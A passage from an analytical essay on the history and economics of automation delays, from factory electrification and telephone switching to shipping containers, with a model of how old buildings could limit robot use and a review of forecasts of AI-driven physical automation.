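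In 1806, half the cotton mills were no more than about three years old. These younger mills were much more productive than the older ones, even after Juhász and colleagues allowed for the type of spinning machine and the number of spindles per worker, which suggests that better machines don't fully explain the rise in cotton productivity. If the main difficulty had been learning to run the machines, the older mills should have had the advantage. The effect of the buildings is harder to separate from that of management, because owners also had to work out how to pay and supervise people who were used to working at home, and a later entrant could copy both a better floor plan and a better way to pay workers.

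A standard mill layout emerged in Britain by about 1830, some 60 years after the first machines. This mostly delayed the full benefit of mechanised spinning rather than its adoption. A mill could become obsolete within a few years of opening, as Amazon's warehouses can, so an "old" mill was one built before anyone knew the right design.

### Telephone operators were part of a larger system

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a switch that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone system, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why full adoption took 89 years.

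The delay had two parts with different causes. For the first 30 years, the switches were not good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found no real improvement in cost or service over its operators. The machines did not match operators' speed and accuracy until about 1917, when AT&T began to recommend them for large cities.

The rest of the telephone system was also designed around operators, who timed calls for billing, helped lost callers and handled emergencies. Customers asked for an exchange by name, which a dial with ten numbers could not transmit. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers, so a caller could dial the first letters of the exchange's name. Each local changeover also required new telephones, new directories, lessons for the public and rewiring at the exchange, and sometimes a new building.

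Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why changing one task can make things worse. Suppose a company performs several activities, such as billing, that all depend on call switching. The cost of an activity is

- 1 − β if people do both the activity and the switching
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does the switching and people do the activity
- 1 − α − β if machines do both

where α is the saving from automating both tasks and β is the benefit of having two methods that fit together. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, for example, the all-manual cost is 0.85. Automating only the switching raises it to 0.90, while automating everything lowers it to 0.65. Whenever β is larger than α/2, a company does better to leave the switching alone until it can change the other activities as well, and then it has to pay for all the changes together.

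This part of the delay came from old equipment, but not from irregularity. AT&T made its own equipment and eventually had a standard procedure it could repeat in town after town. A company that opened an exchange with dial telephones from the start could avoid most of the conversion work. A handful of AT&T's small rivals bought Strowger's switches early, especially for rural exchanges where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night.

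The remaining 59 years had more to do with town size. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and big cities got it first. Of the 50 largest cities in the study, 98% had at least some automatic switching by 1940, compared with 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of the smaller ones.

Feigenbaum and Gross explain this by the number of possible connections, which is Q(Q − 1)/2 for Q subscribers. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, and a city with 45,000 has over a billion. If the cost of manual switching rises in proportion to the number of possible connections, the city gains about 2,000 times as much from automation with 45 times as many customers. That probably exaggerates the difference, because people don't call everyone they could. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of American telephones grew about tenfold, but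 the number of calls grew only sixfold. Still, operators in a large city had to route calls through more exchanges, and a small town had too little work to justify an expensive machine.

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which might have made it slow to cut costs, although regulators gave it some reason to invest by letting it raise its rates to pay for new equipment. The state-run telephone services in Britain and Australia took about as long to automate. Both countries opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, and Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia in 1991. The Depression and the Second World War also slowed automation, but they were too short to explain most of the delay.

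### A fire that cleared old buildings

None of these histories can show what would have happened without the old buildings. The Boston fire of November 1872 comes closer to an experiment because it destroyed a large part of the business district at once.

Boston was already growing quickly before the fire. Many firms lacked modern space, but property prices were rising and owners saw no urgent need to improve their buildings, according to Chicago Booth's *What can natural disasters teach us about economic development*. *Creative Destruction* (Hornbeck and Keniston, 2017) used property records to compare land and buildings in burned and unburned areas. Land values rose substantially on the burned plots and on unburned plots nearby. According to an American Economic Association summary (2017), buildings in the burned area were worth 67% more in 1882 than they would have been without the fire.

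The land values are more informative than the building values, because we would expect new buildings to be worth more than old ones whether or not the old ones had been a barrier. As an invented example, suppose a plot of land is worth $20,000 and the old building on it is worth $30,000. A new building would cost $100,000 and make the whole property worth $120,000. After paying for construction, the owner would have $20,000 of value instead of $50,000, so the old building stays. If it burns down, the owner rebuilds, but has still lost $30,000.

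Now suppose that each new building also adds $7,500 to the value of each of four neighbouring properties, perhaps because it attracts customers to the street. If all five owners rebuild, each plot gains $30,000 from its neighbours, which makes up for the loss of the old building. No owner would have started this alone, since most of the benefit of the first new building would go to the neighbours. Hornbeck and Keniston found gains of about this relative size, with land values rising by about as much as the burned buildings had been worth. They also argue that each improvement encouraged others nearby.

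This is good evidence that old buildings can stay in use longer than is best for a city as a whole. The fire's path had little to do with which owners planned to rebuild, so cause and effect are easier to separate here than in the histories of factories and telephones.

But Hornbeck and Keniston measured land and buildings, not the machines inside. The new buildings might have made machinery easier to install, or they might just have been bigger and better located for shops. The mechanism also depends on neighbouring buildings having different owners. A hospital that owns all its buildings gets the full benefit of altering them, so it has no reason to wait for others to go first. Like the mill owners, it may still wait because its old building works well enough, but in that case clearing the site would not necessarily leave anyone better off.

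A street plan can outlast nearly all the buildings on it. After the fire, the city wanted to take land to widen the streets, but owners mostly resisted because they were in a hurry to rebuild.

### Slow tractors without an old-site problem

The tractor spread slowly through American farming between 1910 and 1960, while farmers went on using horses and mules. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) reproduced this slow spread with an economic model in which nothing prevents farmers from choosing the cheapest method. Existing farms, with their stables, harnesses and horse-drawn equipment, therefore may not have caused the delay.

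In the model, tractors became better over time, and horses became unprofitable only once wages rose. A simple version of the farmer's choice shows how this works. A tractor is cheaper than horses when

w × H > K

where w is the hourly wage, H is the number of hours of work the tractor saves per acre, and K is the extra cost per acre of owning and running it. If a tractor saves ten hours and costs $3 more (invented figures), it is worthwhile only when wages are above 30 cents an hour. At 20 cents, the farmer should keep the horses, even on a perfectly flat new farm. If a better tractor cuts the extra cost to $1.50, the threshold drops to 15 cents and the same farmer should switch.

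A long delay alone therefore does not show that there was an obstacle. Likewise, the shaver factory in Zhuhai probably used manual labor instead of robots because wages were low.

The model's fit doesn't prove that existing farms had no effect, since another model might fit just as well. Replacing old equipment also has a cost in a "frictionless" model. This one includes the price of horses and mules, and a farmer with healthy horses has less reason to buy a tractor than one whose horses are about to die. Economists can treat the animals and equipment already in use as an ordinary cost, which still delays the new machine even though farmers aren't making a mistake by waiting.

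*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) attributes part of the delay instead to early tractors being suited to far fewer crops and kinds of fieldwork than later ones. They could pull a plough over open ground, but most could not drive between rows of growing maize without crushing it. A farmer who needed horses for that work had to feed them all year anyway, which made the tractor less attractive for ploughing as well. Manufacturers solved this with tractors that had more ground clearance and wheels spaced to fit between the rows.

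In both accounts, tractors spread because they improved and the alternative became more expensive, and farms didn't have to change much first. If anything, engineers adapted the tractor to existing farms by making one that fit between rows.

### Changing the tomato and the port

Researchers changed the tomato to suit the mechanical harvester. In the 1940s the breeder Jack Hanna at the University of California, Davis, began developing a tomato for mechanical picking, and the engineer Coby Lorenzen later designed a harvester for it. Ordinary tomatoes bruised easily. They also ripened over several weeks, so workers picked each field several times, taking only the ripe ones. The new variety was tougher and ripened nearly all at once, so the machine could cut the whole plant, shake off the fruit and pass it to workers who rode along and sorted it.

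The new tomato that made mechanical harvesting possible is an example of what Autor called environmental control, applied to a crop. Machines harvested less than 5% of California's processing tomatoes in 1964 and about 95% in 1968. At the end of 1964 the United States ended the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican workers to American farms, and growers expected to have trouble finding pickers. That fear probably explains why so many of them bought machines in the same few years.

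Growers could also replace the old tomatoes unusually quickly because they plant a new crop every year. If the machine had required a different kind of fruit tree, they would have had to pull up orchards with decades of harvests left. The tougher tomatoes were fine for sauce and ketchup, but people still picked most fresh-market tomatoes by hand.

The shipping container required a much larger redesign. Before containers, dockworkers carried sacks, barrels and crates on and off ships piece by piece. In April 1956 the American trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted oil tanker. His company calculated that loading them cost about 16 cents a ton, compared with nearly $6 for loose cargo.

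That is a saving of about 97%, but containers were of little use without equipment to handle them. Feigenbaum and Gross mention the container as another case in which automating one task required large investments elsewhere, including in ships, ports and skilled labour. Shipping lines needed ships with racks for containers, ports needed large cranes, and railways and lorries had to be able to carry the same boxes. Companies also disagreed about container sizes, and there were no international standards until the late 1960s. The first regular container services across the Atlantic began in 1966, and by the early 1980s containers were common on most major trade routes.

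Old ports were an obstacle to container shipping. Many had narrow piers with warehouses along the edge and city streets behind them, which left no room for thousands of containers. But shipping lines could use other sites without waiting for these ports to change. Cargo moved from the piers of Manhattan and Brooklyn to open land in New Jersey, and from San Francisco to Oakland. London's older docks closed between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, while Tilbury and Felixstowe handled the containers. The old sites mostly lost their work to new ones, some of which, once established, were hard to automate.

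Unions and regulation also slowed the change. Dockworkers in several countries went on strike or demanded compensation for lost jobs, and American regulators had kept shipping and trucking apart. Both probably delayed it by years in some places, but even a port with no unions would have needed cranes and space.

Container ports could move to new sites because a ship can unload 20 miles down the coast and a lorry can carry the cargo the rest of the way. A plumber has to repair pipes where they are. The history of container shipping is therefore more relevant to automating warehouses and factories than to automating repairs in homes, hospitals and tunnels.

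### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Approximate period | Main cause of delay | Part played by old sites or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory electrification | 1883 to the 1920s | Factories arranged around shafts, unsuitable machine tools and a lack of cheap power | Large, especially for the last factories to change |
| French cotton mills | 1806 to 1840, for the full benefit | Nobody knew how to design or manage a mill | Small at first, then larger as early mills became outdated |
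| Telephone exchanges, first stage | 1889 to 1919 | Poor switches and a system designed around operators | Moderate |
| Telephone exchanges, second stage | 1919 to 1978 | Little to gain in small towns | Small |
| Tractors | 1910 to 1960 | Low wages and limited early machines | Small |
| Tomato harvester | 1940s to 1968 | Fruit that a machine would damage | Small, since growers replant every year |
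| Shipping container | 1956 to the early 1980s | Ships, ports and transport designed for loose cargo | Large, but trade could move to new ports |

Old sites or equipment were a leading cause of delay in two of the six histories, electrification and the container, and a partial cause in the telephone's first 30 years. In the others, the machine, the crop, wages or a lack of knowledge mattered more.

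Historians tend to write about changes that were surprisingly slow, so long delays in adopting new technology are probably less common than these cases suggest. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that hybrid seed corn, which did not require farmers to change much else, spread quickly wherever it suited local conditions.

The telephone also shows that the length of a delay can be misleading about its cause. AT&T took 30 years to make automatic switching work and another 59 to install it everywhere. The strong claim's test compares those two periods, so existing exchanges would look like the bigger problem. But most of the second period was due to how little automatic switching saved in small towns. Even a brand-new exchange on Santa Catalina Island, where AT&T closed its last manual switchboard, would have had few customers.

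In the two cases where old sites mattered most, the main trouble was that they suited the previous technology. They didn't vary much, since steam-powered factories had much the same shafts and belts, and many ports had similar narrow piers. The histories are therefore better evidence about the age of buildings and equipment than about irregularity. An owner who needs a different floor plan to make a robot worth buying would be in almost exactly the position of mill owners in 1900, who hardly had to deal with the kind of variation that a robot able to open any door would handle.

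## How long will today's buildings and equipment last?

Owners in England demolished only 4,240 homes in the year to March 2026, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Housing supply* (2026). That is about one home in 6,000. At that rate, replacing every home with one designed for robots would take thousands of years. But an estimate of how long old buildings could delay the use of robots also has to consider that owners can alter a home without demolishing it, that robots can already do some chores in existing homes, and that most appliances wear out within 20 years.

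### Homes rarely disappear

England has about 25.6 million homes. The English Housing Survey's *Profile of households and dwellings* (2025) reports that 20% of owner-occupied homes, 32% of privately rented homes and 6% of social housing date from before 1919. That is about 5 million homes, or a fifth of the total. The high share among private rentals matters because tenants usually can't widen a door to make room for a robot, and landlords would pay for the work without getting the benefit. The European Commission's *A Renovation Wave for Europe* (2020) calls such split incentives one of the strongest barriers to energy renovation.

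In the United States, the median owner-occupied home was 42 years old in 2024, up from 31 in 2005, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Almost Half of the Owner-Occupied Homes Built Before 1980* (2026). With no building or demolition, the median would have risen by 19 years instead of 11.

*American Housing Survey Components of Inventory Change* (Eggers and Moumen, 2020) uses a survey that returns to the same American homes every two years. Of 134.8 million homes in 2015, about a million had permanently left the housing stock by 2017, or 0.37% a year. But this includes homes that owners had split in two or merged with the one next door, and mobile homes that had moved. Demolition, fire and natural disasters removed only 325,200 homes, or 0.12% a year. That rate could be as high as 0.27%, because another 410,200 permanent losses had no defined cause.

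In the European Union, 85% of buildings were built before 2001. The European Commission expected in 2020 that 85 to 95% of existing buildings would still be standing in 2050, which implies a loss of roughly 0.2 to 0.5% a year.

New construction lowers the share of old homes much faster than demolition does. English builders completed 186,640 homes in 2025–26, 44 for every one demolished. If they continue at that pace for 20 years, about 12% of England's homes will be less than 20 years old. But nearly all of today's homes will still be standing, with the same stairs and pipes, so the amount of work in old homes can stay almost the same even as their share falls.

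### Workplaces, vehicles and networks

Commercial buildings last a long time as well. The median American commercial building was 36 years old in 2018, and 46% dated from before 1980, according to Electrical Contractor. In 2012, about half dated from before 1980, according to Site Selection's *The Survey Says*. The number of commercial buildings grew by 6% between the two surveys, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *CBECS 2018 Preliminary Results Flipbook*. So the number of pre-1980 buildings fell by about 2.5% in six years, or 0.4% a year. This estimate is crude because "about half" could mean 49% or 51%, which would put the annual decline anywhere from nearly zero to 0.8%.

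Owners replace industrial machines sooner than buildings. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis assumes an average service life of 16 years for metalworking machinery when it estimates the value of the country's equipment, which implies that owners replace about 6% a year. Some machines run for decades longer than this accounting assumption, especially in small workshops. Cars and light lorries on American roads were nearly 13 years old on average in 2025, and 4 to 5% leave the road each year.

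Water and power networks have lifespans closer to those of buildings. In a 2018 survey by Utah State University, American and Canadian utilities were replacing about 0.8% of their water mains a year. At that rate, replacing them all would take 125 years. The US Department of Energy reported in 2015 that 70% of large transformers and transmission lines were at least 25 years old.

| Stock | Age | Approximate share that leaves or that owners replace each year |
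|---|---|---|
| Homes, England | A fifth from before 1919 | 0.02% |
| Homes, United States | Median 42 years (owner-occupied) | 0.12% |
| Buildings, European Union | 85% from before 2001 | 0.2–0.5% (forecast) |
| Commercial buildings, United States | Median 36 years in 2018 | 0.4% (crude estimate) |
| Water mains, United States and Canada | | 0.8% |
| Cars and light lorries, United States | Average nearly 13 years | 4–5% |
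| Metalworking machinery, United States | | 6% (assumed) |

Factory owners will replace most of their equipment within 20 years, and they can choose new machines that are easier for robots to work with. Water pipes last much longer, so someone will still have to dig up or repair old ones for the rest of the century, however new pipes are designed.

### What a robot handles changes sooner than the walls

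Only 14% of American homes in 2024 were built in 2010 or later, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Structural and geographic characteristics of U.S. homes, by owner or renter status* (2026). But 89% of homes with a refrigerator had a main refrigerator less than 15 years old, according to the agency's *Appliances in U.S. homes, by owner or renter status, 2024* (2026).

| Appliance | Under 10 years old | 20 years or older |
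|---|---|---|
| Main refrigerator | 73% | 5% |
| Clothes washer | 77% | 4% |
| Clothes dryer | 72% | 5% |
| Dishwasher | 73% | 5% |
| Separate freezer | 64% | 10% |
| Second refrigerator | 56% | 11% |

Second refrigerators are older than main ones, probably because many households move their old refrigerator to the garage when they buy a new one. Old objects can therefore stay in a home after their replacements arrive, though a robot that cooks dinner will mostly use the newer refrigerator.

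If every manufacturer began making washing machines that a robot could operate by wireless signal, about three-quarters of homes with a washing machine would have one of these within ten years. Nobody would have to pay for a retrofit, since households would have bought new machines anyway. But newer machines aren't always easier for robots to use. A smooth touch panel has no knob for a gripper to turn, and each new model adds to the variety robots must handle.

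Furniture also moves in and out with the people who own it. Door handles, taps and locks can stay for decades, but an owner can swap a round knob for a lever in a few minutes. Stairs, pipes and wiring are much more expensive to change. A laundry robot would therefore work mostly with recent objects, even in a house from 1900, as long as it could get from the bedroom to the washing machine. A robot plumber, however, would work mostly with the parts of the house that last longest.

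### A model of turnover and retrofitting

A simple model can combine these rates with what robots can already do. Take all the sites where robots can't yet work. Each year, owners replace a share d of them with new sites that suit robots, which leaves 1 − d. They also retrofit a share r of those that remain, so the share still unsuitable after one year is (1 − d)(1 − r). After t years of this, the share that owners have made suitable is

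R = 1 − ((1 − d)(1 − r))ᵗ

Suppose that d is 1% and nobody retrofits anything. After 20 years, 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of the sites are still unsuitable, and R is 18%. If owners also retrofit 3% of the remaining unsuitable sites each year, the unsuitable share is multiplied by 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.9603 each year. After 20 years, 44% of the sites are still unsuitable, so R is about 56%.

Now suppose that robots can already work in a share g of all sites as they stand. Only the other 1 − g need to change, so the accessible share is

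g + (1 − g)R

With g at 60% and R at 56%, this is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.56, or about 82%. All three inputs are invented, so it is more useful to look at how much the result changes when they change.

| Change to the example | g | d | r | R after 20 years | Accessible sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1% | 3% | 56% | 82% |
| No replacement | 60% | 0 | 3% | 46% | 78% |
| No retrofitting | 60% | 1% | 0 | 18% | 67% |
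| Robots work in fewer sites now | 30% | 1% | 3% | 56% | 69% |
| Robots work in more sites now | 90% | 1% | 3% | 56% | 96% |
| Low replacement and retrofitting | 60% | 0.12% | 1% | 20% | 68% |

Stopping demolition lowers the result by only four percentage points, about as much as lowering g by nine points. Nobody knows g to within nine points for most tasks, because few tests have been done in unfamiliar homes. A 1% demolition rate is also far above the real rates for homes. At the American rate of 0.12% a year, demolition would take nearly 600 years to remove half of today's homes. The result depends mainly on how many sites robots can enter without changes and, if that share is low, on how quickly owners retrofit the rest.

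### What retrofit rates are realistic?

Renovation rates offer a rough guide to r, the share of buildings retrofitted for robots each year. In 2020 the European Commission reported that owners renovate 11% of EU buildings in some way each year. The rate was about 1% for energy renovations and 0.2% for deep renovations, which cut energy use by at least 60%. If robot retrofits happened at these rates, with no demolition, the share of buildings retrofitted after 20 years, R, would be 90%, 18% and 4% respectively.

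The 90% figure is too high even for ordinary renovation, because some owners renovate the same building repeatedly while others do nothing. Still, a robot retrofit could fall anywhere in this range, depending on its cost. Fitting a lever handle is a small addition to a renovation the owner has already planned. Widening corridors or installing a lift is more like a deep renovation, and most of the cost is for local work that AI won't make much cheaper soon.

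Government support may not raise the rate quickly either. In 2020 the European Commission set out to at least double the energy renovation rate by 2030, but its *Energy Performance of Buildings Directive* page, which includes events from 2026, still gives the rate as 1%. Energy renovation at least saves owners money on heating, while making a building suitable for robots brings them no return until there is a robot worth buying.

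### When the hardest sites are left over

The formula gives every unsuitable site the same chance of replacement or retrofitting each year. This is clearly wrong for appliances. About 15% of main refrigerators are less than two years old, which suggests that households acquire new ones at a rate of about 7.4% a year. If every refrigerator had a 7.4% chance of being replaced each year, regardless of age, 21% would be over 20 years old. Only 5% are, because old refrigerators break down. The formula therefore exaggerates how long old appliances last.

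It also treats d and r as independent, although few owners would retrofit a building they were about to demolish. This assumption has little effect on the example. If owners never did both to the same site, the yearly change would be 4% instead of 3.97%, and R would rise by less than half a point.

A more serious problem is that both rates probably depend on why robots can't work at a site. Robots will usually enter the easiest places first. The remaining 40% in the example will more often have narrow stairs, awkward doors and missing drawings, which also make a site expensive to alter. If owners retrofit only 0.5% of these sites a year, R falls from 56% to 26%, and the accessible share falls from 82% to 70%.

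Uneven retrofitting lowers the accessible share even when the average retrofit rate starts at 3% a year. Suppose owners retrofit half of the unsuitable sites at 6% a year and never touch the other half. After 20 years, R is 47% and the accessible share is 79%. More than three-quarters of the sites still unsuitable by then are in the half that owners never retrofit, so progress slows after that.

Historic buildings may belong to such a group. EU countries can exempt them from energy renovation requirements, and the law protects many of them from alterations a robot might need. Demolition has the opposite effect to some extent. Eggers and Moumen found that older and cheaper homes were more likely to leave the American housing stock, and that about 12% of severely inadequate homes left within two years, at least temporarily. But a home in bad condition isn't necessarily difficult for robots,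 and such losses are too rare to change the overall result much.

The formula leaves out the rise in g that better robots would bring during the 20 years. If g rose to 80% and R for the remaining sites stayed at 56%, the accessible share would be 91%. R would probably fall, though, because the remaining 20% would be an even harder group. With R at 26%, the share would still be 85%, more than in the original example.

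### A share of sites is not a share of work

Lighting upgrades in American commercial buildings look rarer when measured by number of buildings than by floor space. Electrical Contractor reports from the 2018 survey that about 2.4 million of the 2.7 million buildings from before 1980 had never had a lighting upgrade. These were 89% of the buildings but had only 63% of the floor space, because the owners of large buildings upgraded more often.

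A robot retrofit has a similar fixed cost, so large sites will probably get retrofits first too. In 2012, buildings over 100,000 square feet made up about 2% of American commercial buildings but had about 35% of the floor space. If physical work were proportional to floor space, which is only roughly true, robots in those buildings alone could reach about a third of the physical work in commercial buildings.

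For repairs, the difference probably goes the other way, because old homes need more of them. The National Association of Home Builders expects ageing American housing to increase the market for remodelling. Suppose the 18% of sites still closed to robots in the main example each need three times as much work as the others. Robots could enter the other 82% of sites, but these would account for only 61% of the work.

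Robots would do a smaller share of the work still, since Amazon expects its newest warehouse design to need half the usual labour. If robots took over half of the work wherever they could enter, the 61% would fall to about 30%.

### How to measure the missing numbers

The accessible share g depends on the task and on how reliable the robot has to be. It may be close to 100% for folding towels at a table and close to zero for replacing a corroded pipe. To estimate it for one task, researchers could choose homes at random from a housing register, run the same robot several times in each, and count the homes where its success rate is high enough to be useful. With 100 homes, the estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, and with about 370 it would be accurate to within five. The 30 homes that Figure rented near San Francisco were too few for this, and they weren't a random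 sample of any housing stock.

A cheaper method would give an upper limit on the number of homes where a particular robot could work. Surveyors already inspect homes for the English Housing Survey, so they could also record door widths, steps and types of handle. Researchers could then calculate how many homes the robot could physically get around in, without sending it to any of them.

To measure r, surveys need to follow the same buildings over time, as the American one does, and record whether the owner has altered anything for a robot. The results would be most useful alongside robot tests in the same buildings, since a 3% retrofit rate does little to extend automation if all the alterations are in places where robots could already work. Few homes will have such alterations yet, so sales of adapters that connect old lifts and doors to robots might be a better early measure. Surveys of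 workplaces should also record how many hours of physical work people do there, because counting buildings alone gives a corner shop the same weight as a hospital.

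## What do forecasts of physical automation assume about existing sites?

Some forecasters expect robots to build so many new factories that existing sites hardly matter. Others expect AI to spread slowly because organisations change slowly, and some doubt that robot hands will soon be good enough for most manual work. None of them treats old buildings as the main obstacle, and they leave many of their assumptions about existing sites unstated.

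### Robots that build new factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from the organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that once AI can do most mental work, robots could build factories that make more robots, which would build more factories. They expect this to begin with AI watching manual workers through cameras, advising them as they work and helping to run their firms. They estimate that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people leaving office jobs for manual ones would double it again, raising it about tenfold in total.

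This first stage would take place in existing factories, so the estimate assumes that their machines can handle the extra output. If a factory already uses its machines at 75% of their capacity, better workers can raise its output by only a third before it needs more machines or faster ones. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this a little by assuming a smaller improvement for firms, because AI without advanced robots would be slow to improve physical equipment. A tenfold rise still seems far too high for a steelworks or a paper mill, where the machines limit output.

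In the next stage, robots replace the workers. To estimate how fast the number of robots could grow, Davidson and Hadshar divide the value of the physical capital in American manufacturing by the value that manufacturing adds in a year. The result is about two, so factories would need roughly two years to produce their own value in new equipment. Better management by AI might cut this to about one year, whereas the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

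The note also briefly covers existing sites. Many of the first robots would be humanoid, because people operate most of today's equipment. Existing factories would switch from other products to robots before anyone had to build new factories. In a footnote, Davidson and Hadshar add that people might keep running the old machines while robots operate new ones. In that case, nobody would need to get robots working in a factory from the 1960s, as long as enough people were willing to work there.

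In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar growth rate from more detailed data. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and structures it holds. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it could, output would double about once a year, even with 2017 production methods. If it reinvested only half that amount, output would double every 20 months.

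Binder argues explicitly for building new factories. An automated factory should cost little more than an ordinary one, and production needs dexterity today because people designed every process around human hands. The forecast growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace babysitters or doctors, and presumably doesn't depend on whether it can replace plumbers in old houses. Output could therefore double several times while people still did nearly all the repairs in existing homes.

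### Ports, power and mines

New factories would still need electricity, metal and a way to ship their products, and at first these would have to come from existing infrastructure. The first part of Binder's earlier series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starts from a scenario in which free robots or AIs replace every worker in the economy. It then examines how fast the existing factories, machines and infrastructure could produce more of themselves. This scenario leaves out the cost of fitting robots into today's mines and ports.

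Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. People could therefore staff old ports for years. But a port that handles 20 times as much cargo also needs far more quay, and somebody has to find room for it and build it.

Binder is less worried about mining, because it makes up only about 1% of output and even large cost increases would barely slow growth. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Binder expects total output to take several years to double the first time, because today's economy has few robots and few machine tools for making them.

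Construction also takes time. According to a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, output would still double in about 1.1 years if structures took six months to build and equipment took just over one month. Six months is optimistic compared with the roughly two years Amazon takes to convert a warehouse, or the ten years it took to automate Paris Métro Line 4.

A simple formula shows how much longer delays would matter. Suppose output would grow at a rate r without delays, and every investment takes T years before it produces anything. The actual growth rate g then satisfies

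g × e^(gT) = r

because today's new capacity comes from investment made T years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(gT). If output would double every year without delays, r is about 0.69.

| Delay before an investment produces anything | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| Six months | 1.3 years |
| Two years | 2 years |
| Ten years | 4.6 years |

Even if every factory and power line took as long as Line 4, output would double in under five years, compared with a few decades today. This supports Binder's claim that delays would slow such growth without stopping it. But the formula assumes that every delayed project eventually succeeds, whereas Auckland's port gave up on automation after six years.

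Fast growth might delay the automation of old buildings. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast with Binder, discusses why cheap, disposable infrastructure would make sense in a fast-growing economy. The annuity factor suggests a reason. If investors can earn 10% a year elsewhere, five years of savings are worth 38% as much as savings that last forever. If they can double their money every year, five years of savings are worth 97% as much, so hardly anyone would pay extra for durability.

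Adapting an old building would have to compete with those returns too. In the earlier example, a robot that saved $80,000 a year for five years was worth $303,000 to an owner who wanted a 10% annual return. An owner who could double their money every year elsewhere would pay only about $78,000. The robot's total cost at a one-off site was $300,000, so it would have to fall by about three-quarters. It might well fall that far, since robots would be getting cheaper very quickly.

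Binder does not predict when AGI will arrive, and mentions both 2030 and 2050 as possibilities. A user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown that such growth is possible, but very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the calculation assumes that robots will be able to do the work.

### Organisations that are slow to change

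The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect the transformation AI brings to take decades, though Prospect reports that Narayanan expects it to be as transformative as electricity or the internet.

Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as a large language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Some people then adopt the product early, and much later everyone adapts to it. Both examples are software. The technology publisher O'Reilly adds the example of business software, which on this view will take decades to redesign, however fast AI improves.

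Narayanan and Kapoor's essay discusses buildings mainly through the history of factory electrification, from which owners gained little until they changed the layout of their factories. The general argument, though, is about organisations. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks they understate AI's impact, but agrees that human organisation and institutional change can slow its spread. Robots' physical access to buildings is not part of the argument, so any assumptions behind it about old buildings are implicit.

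Organisations and their buildings often age together, so their effects on automation are hard to separate. A hospital that moves into a new building keeps its purchasing rules, contracts with porters and habits. A cleaning start-up such as Tau has no old habits but works in other people's flats. If start-ups automated work in old buildings while established organisations in new ones did not, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably be right about the cause. The reverse pattern would suggest that buildings matter more.

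A later guide on the AI as Normal Technology website adds that the social effects of even today's AI are hard to predict three to five years ahead, because they depend on how people and technology interact. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of slow automation as well as fast.

Binder replies to arguments of this kind that slow diffusion can delay rapid growth but not prevent it, and that a delay of a few years matters little when the arrival date of AGI is uncertain by decades. Binder also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, especially in software. For robots, this comparison assumes that they can work in existing sites as people do, which is much of what is in dispute. An electrician who has just moved to a country can climb the stairs and open the fuse box in almost any house there, but a robot may not be able to.

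The financial incentive to automate would be strong where robots can work around the clock, but many sites don't have that much work. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. If integration costs another five times the price of the robot, the highest multiple in the factory estimates, that rises to 36 weeks. In a workshop with 40 hours of suitable work a week, the same robot, including integration, would take nearly three years to pay for itself. Small sites could therefore lag behind even after robots become cheap and capable.

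In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks also expects slow diffusion, writing that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely and that hardware takes longer. He heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo had a licence for only about 4,000 cars in San Francisco.

But engineers needed most of those 39 years to make the driving good enough. Waymo then spread to 14 cities in about six years. This example looks more like a hard task followed by fairly fast diffusion than like slow diffusion throughout.

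### Hands without a sense of touch

Brooks's main doubt about robots concerns their hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he describes a laboratory video of a person who takes seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With numb fingertips, the same person fumbles and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Figure and Tesla had announced that they would train their humanoids on videos of people, which don't record what the fingers feel.

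Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded elsewhere because engineers already knew how to prepare the data. Speech recognition, for example, benefited from methods that telephone engineers had developed to compress sound while keeping it intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks therefore expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

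Brooks writes that humanoids must be as good as humans at manipulation to take over existing jobs without changes to the workplace. A specialised machine doesn't have to be that good if the workplace is redesigned. Brooks has a stake in this question because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't make humanoids.

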